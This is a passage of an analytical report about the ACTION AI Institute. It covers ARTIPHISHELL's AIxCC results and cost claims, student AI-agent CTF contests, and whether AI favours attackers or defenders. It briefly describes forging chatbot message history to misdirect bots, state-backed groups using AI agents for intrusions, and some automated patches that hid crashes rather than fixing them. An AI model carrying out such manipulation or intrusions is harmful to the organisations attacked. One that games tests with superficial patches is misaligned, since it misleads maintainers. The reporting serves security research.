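| Lacrosse | 1.68 | 5.43 | 3.62 | 0.00 | 42.86% | 9.59 |

Shellphish had the highest share of correct submissions, but the scoring formula gave it very little advantage for this. Shellphish lost 0.1 points for errors, while Team Atlanta lost 0.4. Theori lost only 16.3 points even though fewer than half its submissions were correct, and it finished well ahead of Shellphish.

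Patches and bundles account for 228 of the 257 points separating Shellphish from Team Atlanta. The study's submission counts imply that Shellphish proved 28 flaws and had 11 patches accepted, while Team Atlanta proved 43 and had 31 accepted. Shellphish earned about 4.9 points per accepted patch and Team Atlanta about 5.5, because Team Atlanta was faster. Matching that speed would have earned Shellphish only about 6 more points for its 11 patches, so nearly all of the gap in patch points came from the number of patches.

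The bundle gap follows from this, since a bundle normally needs a patch. All seven of Shellphish's bundles were correct and earned about 3.6 points each. Bundling its four remaining patches would have added roughly 14 points, still leaving the team just short of fourth place.

ARTIPHISHELL's low patch count is harder to explain. Zhang and colleagues link its perfect patch record partly to strict filtering, which may also have removed good patches. They conclude that the team "over-engineered at the expense of reliability" and cite a configuration problem as one reason systems missed flaws that basic tools could handle. They estimate that a system that reliably applied only basic techniques would have placed in the top three. Team Atlanta also described balancing innovation with stability as its greatest challenge.

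Breakdowns distort the comparison between teams. Trail of Bits and Theori stopped scoring partway through, and a bug in 42-b3yond-6ug's submission system blocked most of its patches. The Java results are a fairer measure of ability because nearly all the Java challenges came early, when most systems were still running. Shellphish earned 16.5 points for proofs in Java, ahead of only Lacrosse, while Theori earned 31.6. Breakdowns therefore probably do not fully explain Shellphish's result.

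The logs are too incomplete to trace most individual failures. Taesoo Kim of Team Atlanta co-wrote the study. No author lists an affiliation with Shellphish's three universities, but the finalists could review the passages about their own work.

Shellphish may also have used language models too little. Trail of Bits (2025) called them "money well-spent", noting that the top two teams, Team Atlanta ($29,400) and Trail of Bits ($21,100), had spent the most on them. But seven teams that differed in many other ways are too few to show that the spending caused the success.

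### The institute's account

The ACTION AI Institute presented ARTIPHISHELL as a product of its research and described the patches as "mathematically sound", but the contest did not establish that. A mathematical guarantee would require a proof that the repaired program behaves correctly for every input in some defined set. ARTIPHISHELL and the organisers instead ran tests, which cover only the inputs tried.

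Zhang and colleagues measured how much such tests can miss. They gave two simple patching agents the proofs for the planted flaws. Human reviewers then examined the patches that passed every automatic check, and rejected 20 of 53 from one agent and 26 of 57 from the other. Some patches hid a crash without fixing its cause, and others broke behaviour that the tests did not cover. All 11 of Shellphish's counted patches passed the contest's checks, a good record, but the researchers did not take this as evidence that ARTIPHISHELL had solved the problem.

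The institute also gave $152 as the average cost for the finalists' systems to find and patch a flaw. On DARPA's slide, $152 is the average cost of one successful task of any kind, whether a proof, a patch, an assessment or a bundle, and finding and patching a flaw takes at least two of these. The teams spent $359,000 in the final and, by the study's counts, had 99 patches accepted, or about $3,600 per patch. Shellphish alone spent about $5,250 per patch. These figures include the cost of searches that found nothing and proofs of flaws that no system patched, but a software project using such a system would have to pay for those too. The institute contrasted the $152 with the thousands of dollars that manual repair typically costs, but the systems' cost per accepted patch was also in the thousands.

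The $152 figure is hard to reproduce even as a cost per task. At that price, $359,000 would pay for about 2,360 successes, but the study's tables list about 430 correct submissions, excluding duplicates. DARPA may have counted duplicates, since Lacrosse's system alone generated more than 1,200 proofs for a single flaw.

The 45-minute average likewise covers all the finalists. Shellphish's points per patch imply that its patches arrived, on average, about a third of the way through a challenge, or two to four hours after it opened. DARPA may have started timing after the challenge opened, but ARTIPHISHELL deliberately waited an hour, so it probably did not match the average.

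### Who paid for it

The institute called its mission the "architectural blueprint" for ARTIPHISHELL. Vigna and Kruegel led both the institute and the UCSB side of the team, and the work took place during the NSF award. The institute's plan also included automated bug finding and repair, as part of its thrust on vulnerability assessment. But the contest excluded the cooperation between people and agents that the plan emphasises, and nothing in Zhang and colleagues' description of ARTIPHISHELL resembles the planned game-theoretic guarantees. ARTIPHISHELL's combination of fuzzing, crash analysis and automatic patching owes at least as much to Mechanical Phish as to the institute's plan.

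Shellphish won $2 million from DARPA in the semifinal and nothing in the final, where only the first three places carried prizes. The organisers also covered the system's running costs during the final. The institute did not say how much of its $20 million, if any, went into ARTIPHISHELL. UC Santa Barbara credited students from its own campus, Arizona State and Purdue. Neither its June 2025 announcement nor its *Open AI 10 Billion Tokens*, which celebrates the more than 10 billion tokens (pieces of text) that the lab put through OpenAI's models over two years, mentions the institute. ARTIPHISHELL is therefore best described as work by people affiliated with ACTION, with DARPA as the main identifiable funder and an NSF contribution of unknown size.

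The institute has a looser tie to the winner, Team Atlanta, which included doctoral students of Wenke Lee, the ACTION researcher at Georgia Tech. The institute counted the team among its connections in *AIxCC Finalists* for this reason, but did not claim to have funded the team's system.

### After the contest

Shellphish released ARTIPHISHELL's code in August 2025, and all seven finalists' systems are now in the AI Cyber Challenge's *Open Source Archive*. When Chin, Kim and colleagues examined the code more than half a year later for *OSS-CRS* (2026), they found the systems "largely unusable outside their original teams". Each team had built its own supporting software, designed it for a cloud environment that closed after the final, and connected the parts so tightly that a good fuzzer or patcher was hard to reuse elsewhere. ARTIPHISHELL consisted of 53 separately built software packages.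 Shellphish had added a guide to running it locally, while three other teams had gone further and released standalone versions.

To solve these problems, Chin and colleagues at Georgia Tech and Microsoft built OSS-CRS, a common platform on which several systems can run on one machine, exchange test inputs and patches, and stay within a set budget. They first moved Team Atlanta's system to it and found 10 previously unknown bugs in eight projects, three of them serious. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, later reported that Team Atlanta had used the platform to find 25 vulnerabilities in 16 projects, of which maintainers had fixed nine and confirmed eight more.

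The institute announced that a dedicated startup would turn Shellphish's ARTIPHISHELL from a research prototype into a product, but it did not name the company or give a date.

That product will have to compete with general-purpose models. One of the two simple patching agents Zhang and colleagues tested was Claude Code, Anthropic's ordinary coding assistant, running a model from February 2025. It produced correct patches for 33 of the 63 planted flaws, for $119.53 in model fees. Its task was easier than the finalists' because the researchers supplied the proofs and allowed three runs. Still, 33 is three times the number of ARTIPHISHELL's patches that were accepted.

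Fuzzing Brain's fourth place supports the same conclusion. That team combined standard fuzzing with 23 fairly simple scripts that prompted language models, and it had AI write more than 90% of its code. Models have improved greatly since 2025, and general-purpose agents now find serious flaws in widely used software without a purpose-built system of 53 components. Finding flaws therefore no longer gives ARTIPHISHELL much of an advantage. Its proofs and carefully tested patches may be more valuable, because they save maintainers the work of checking a report and writing the fix.

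## Training students and advising on AI-enabled attacks, 2023 to 2026

General-purpose AI models have also changed how students learn security. In the 2026 capture-the-flag contest at BSidesSF, a San Francisco security conference, 16 teams solved every challenge. The top ten had automated the whole process, according to Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026). Its author, who had come fifth playing alone the year before, estimated that the same player would now come about 75th without a language model. The organisers of UMassCTF (2026), a University of Massachusetts contest, warned that agents could undermine learning, especially for beginners, and announced an "Old Fashioned" division. The ACTION Institute instead made building agents part of its contest.

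### The relaunched iCTF

The iCTF did not take place in 2022. It returned in December 2023 with the institute as sponsor, and teams now solve separate challenges over about a week instead of attacking each other's servers. High-school students and undergraduates compete separately, and each team needs an academic adviser vetted by the organisers.

The new contest is much smaller. UC Santa Barbara says almost 400 teams took part in 2019, when anyone could enter. By the third day of the 2024 contest, 48 teams had scored points. The ACTION Institute listed 16 high-school and 25 undergraduate teams, which leaves seven unexplained. Challenges in those first two years had AI themes, such as fooling an AI agent or reverse-engineering a model, but students solved them in the traditional way.

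In March 2026 the organisers added challenges for AI agents to solve. CSAW's *Agentic Automated CTF 2025* (2025) had already asked students to build agents for capture-the-flag challenges. In an ordinary iCTF challenge, a student looks for the flag in a downloaded file or a remote service. In an agent challenge, as Shellphish's *The 2026 iCTF Competition* explains, the team uploads an agent to the server, and the agent must find the flag without further help.

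Teams draw their agents as diagrams in a visual editor, Shellphish's *Agentish*. Each box in the diagram is a step, such as a request to a language model, and each challenge can supply tools for the agent to use. Suppose that the flag is inside a compiled program and the tools can list and inspect the program's functions. A team might design the agent like this:

1. A language model reads the list of functions and picks one that might handle the flag.
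2. Another step inspects that function with the challenge's tools.
3. A "router" step checks the result. If the agent has found the flag it stops, and otherwise it goes back to the list.

The server then runs the agent in a sandbox. The hard part for students is anticipating what might go wrong, such as the model repeatedly choosing the same function.

High-school teams had 39 challenges, 16 of them for agents, and submitted 310 flags, according to the ACTION Institute (2026). Undergraduates had 25 challenges and submitted 284 correct flags and 2,318 incorrect ones. Anthropic paid for the high-school prizes of $1,000 to $3,000. Thomas Jefferson High School for Science and Technology in Virginia won the high-school division, and a team from Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham in India won the undergraduate division. The institute did not report how many teams competed or how many flags agents captured,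 so it is hard to tell how well the students' agents worked.

### Camps and summer research

Norfolk State University held its first ACTION-sponsored training camps in summer 2025. Twenty-five high-school students and seven teachers attended the day camp, which taught security through capture-the-flag exercises. The evening camp had 22 university students, including five military veterans (ACTION Institute, 2025). For July 2026, the university planned a separate track with priority for veterans, and it offered all participants a stipend (ACTION Institute).

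The institute also places students in research groups for eight weeks each summer. UCSB took 15 students in 2024 and eight in 2025, from high-school to graduate level. One group examined 20 plugins that websites use to run chatbots (ACTION Institute, 2024). Eight of them, used by more than 1,500 websites, did not check whether the message history was genuine. An attacker could therefore invent earlier messages, which made it 20% to 50% easier to get a chatbot to do something its owner had not intended.

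Another group of students worked on tracing a crash back to the faulty code, a task ARTIPHISHELL also had to perform. They trained a small OpenAI model on crash reports and patches, and it put the right function among its top three suggestions 84% of the time. At Rutgers, a summer 2025 project by two students led to a paper at a conference on multi-agent systems (ACTION Institute).

Undergraduates on the 2027 programme will receive $5,600, plus housing or $2,500 towards it. They don't need research experience, but they must be US citizens or permanent residents, according to the ACTION Institute. Doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers already working at an ACTION university, including international researchers, can move to a partner campus for up to six months.

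The institute has not published an evaluation of what these programmes achieve. It has reported attendance, projects and individual successes, such as a 2025 intern who later won a fellowship to train as a cybersecurity teacher. These reports do not show how many participants went into security work, or how many would have done so anyway. At the institute's annual review in June 2026, Natalie Jones spoke about opportunities for evaluating its programmes, according to the ACTION Institute (2026).

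### Why attackers may gain first

On 24 June 2026 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the government, released *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity*. Vigna wrote the report with Nadya Bliss, who directs a national security institute at Arizona State University, and Paul England, a consultant who previously worked at Microsoft Research. They expect AI to help attackers more than defenders in the near term, but think defenders could gain the advantage later.

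The report makes no formal recommendations. Its authors alone are responsible for the content, so it does not give the ACTION Institute's official position. Vigna also leads a threat-prevention group at the technology company Broadcom. According to the National Academies, the authors declared no competing interests, but Vigna works on cyber defence in both jobs and the report argues for more investment in that field.

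The argument is that AI worsens an old imbalance between attackers, who need only one way in, and defenders, who have to protect everything. AI speeds up attackers' work more because software can quickly look for flaws, write exploits and compose deceptive emails, and can try again after a failure. Defenders have to decide which alerts are real, coordinate with other teams and install patches without breaking anything. An agent might write a patch in minutes, but a hospital would still have to check that its patient records system worked afterwards.

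The advantage may be temporary, but Bliss and colleagues do not predict how long it will last. They acknowledge that there is no accepted way to measure how well AI performs attacks or defences. Their forecast therefore rests mainly on reasoning about the two kinds of work.

Governments and companies could try to slow the attackers by controlling access to the best models, limiting the models' distribution or restricting exports of AI hardware. Bliss and colleagues think such measures could work only temporarily. The abilities spread because developers in several countries release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

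Anthropic's Claude Mythos provided an example while the three were writing. Anthropic limited the model's release and gave selected organisations early access through Project Glasswing, a programme that United States Cybersecurity Magazine (2026) describes as a response to the model's ability to find and exploit flaws. Bliss told ASU News in *AI is a cybersecurity problem — and also a solution* (2026) that limiting a model's release was not enough and that society needed more resilient systems.

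Many organisations now check for flaws, review alerts and plan for breaches as separate, occasional tasks. In the longer term, Bliss and colleagues hope that AI will do all of this continuously, using a shared, up-to-date picture of the network. If it detected a break-in through one server, for example, it could immediately look for the same flaw on every other server and start repairs.

Defenders could gain more from such a system than attackers because they can see their own code, settings and logs, which an intruder has to discover. But many organisations don't know exactly what is on their networks and would need to find out before they could benefit. Attackers could also target the defensive AI itself, and an agent with permission to shut down servers could do serious damage if tricked. This is one reason ACTION's researchers work on guardrails.

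Money and incentives also affect security. In the late 1990s, companies connected computers to the internet faster than they secured them, partly because new features were easier to demonstrate than security. Major breaches, regulation and cyber insurance later pushed them to do more. Galvin (2026) reports in *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* that England wants policymakers to shorten the time before defenders gain the advantage.

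This vision of connected defences closely resembles the ACTION Institute's own research plan. Since Vigna leads the institute and co-wrote the report, the resemblance is not independent support for the plan. *Frontier AI’s Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Potter, Guo and colleagues, 2025) surveyed experts and reviewed benchmarks and earlier research. It found that attackers already used AI widely, while defenders used it little, especially for repairing flaws and deploying the fixes. The experts expected attackers to keep an advantage that would gradually shrink. This paper is not independent support either, because ACTION's Dawn Song co-wrote it. She also advised Bliss and colleagues.

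### Attacks and tests since 2025

Real attacks offer a better test of the forecast. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including government bodies and companies in technology and finance. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), who studied how to detect such attacks, report that AI agents did 80% to 90% of the work. The case supports the claim that AI can take over much of an attacker's work, but the percentage doesn't measure how many of the 30 organisations the group broke into.

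In April 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute found that Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could each complete a simulated 32-step network intrusion without human help. The models it tested in 2023 could barely complete apprentice-level security tasks. The simulated networks were small and weakly defended, so the result does not show that the models could break into a well-protected company. It does illustrate the limits of controlling access, because restricting Mythos alone would not have affected GPT-5.5, which had a similar ability.

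Attackers have used AI in other ways, according to Mittelsteadt and colleagues. In June 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team documented Russian state-sponsored hackers using malware that got its commands from a language model during the attack, instead of containing prewritten ones. In February 2026 researchers discovered an intrusion into Mexican government bodies and water utilities in which the attackers had used both Claude and OpenAI's models.

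Nobody knows how common such attacks are. Mittelsteadt and colleagues argue that policymakers have no empirical basis for judging the threat, because methods for detecting attacks by AI agents are still undeveloped. The known cases show that attackers can use AI effectively, but not that they are gaining on defenders overall.

### The case that AI already favours defenders

The best case for the defenders starts from the fact that any fixed piece of software has a limited number of flaws. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) discusses a 2019 finding by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe that when both sides invest more in finding these flaws, the extra spending helps the attacker at low levels of investment and the defender at high levels. The attacker at first finds flaws that the defender has missed, but the defender can eventually find nearly all of them.

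In an invented example, a program has 20 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find any given flaw with probability p, independently of each other. If the defender repairs every flaw it finds, the expected number of flaws the attacker can use is 20 × p × (1 − p).

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Expected flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 |
| 10% | 1.8 |
| 50% | 5.0 |
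| 90% | 1.8 |
| 99% | 0.2 |

The attacker gains if AI raises both sides from 1% to 50%, but the defender gains if it raises both from 50% to 99%. The defender does better still if both sides use similar AI and tend to find the same flaws, or if the defender searches first. Google used AI to find a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine, and fixed it before the code was released. The curl project now receives more reports of confirmed flaws than it did before AI, according to Mittelsteadt and colleagues. AIxCC also showed that AI systems could repair many flaws without help.

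Defenders have another advantage once an attack begins. An attacker may need only one way in, but must then avoid detection at every later step. If a network has a 2% chance of catching an intruder at each of 32 steps, and the steps are independent, the intruder gets through unnoticed about 52% of the time. Raising the chance of detection to 5% per step cuts this to 19%. Mittelsteadt and colleagues also argue that modest improvements in detection could greatly reduce attackers' success. But they warn that AI agents can vary their methods and blend in with legitimate agents, which would make each step harder to detect.

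The defenders' case is weakest on repair. If both sides find 99% of the 20 flaws but the defender has fixed only half of those it found, the attacker can use about 10 flaws, compared with 0.2 if the defender had fixed every flaw it found. Many companies do not prioritize installing security patches, and changes to software keep adding new flaws.

Murphy and Stone also point out that many organisations invest very little in security. In a UK government survey, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40% used two-factor authentication. Neglecting security used to be less risky because skilled attackers were scarce and focused on the most profitable targets. AI makes each attack cheaper, so smaller or less profitable targets become worth attacking.

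AI may therefore already benefit a large software company that checks its code before release and patches quickly, while putting a small water utility with old equipment at greater risk. Bliss and colleagues' near-term forecast is most convincing for organisations like the utility.

### Agents that can serve either side

An agent that finds flaws for a defender can usually find them for an attacker too. ARTIPHISHELL's proofs of vulnerability help maintainers, but they also give an attacker a starting point for an exploit, and Mechanical Phish had already automated the step from flaw to exploit in 2016. Murphy and Stone explain that these abilities are hard to control because companies train models to write code for ordinary commercial reasons, and the same skill helps the models find and exploit flaws. A cyberattack also needs no laboratory or rare material.

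ACTION researchers study both attack and defence. Student posters at the June 2026 review covered finding flaws and automating their exploitation, and institute researchers organised the December workshop to bring specialists in attacking AI together with network defenders (ACTION Institute). Realistic attacks help researchers test whether a defence works, but publishing the methods can also help criminals.

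In an open letter in October 2026, scientists discussed containing AI models with strong hacking abilities. A company can restrict a model that runs only on its own computers. Shellphish has much less control over ARTIPHISHELL because it has published the code and cannot recall copies others have downloaded.
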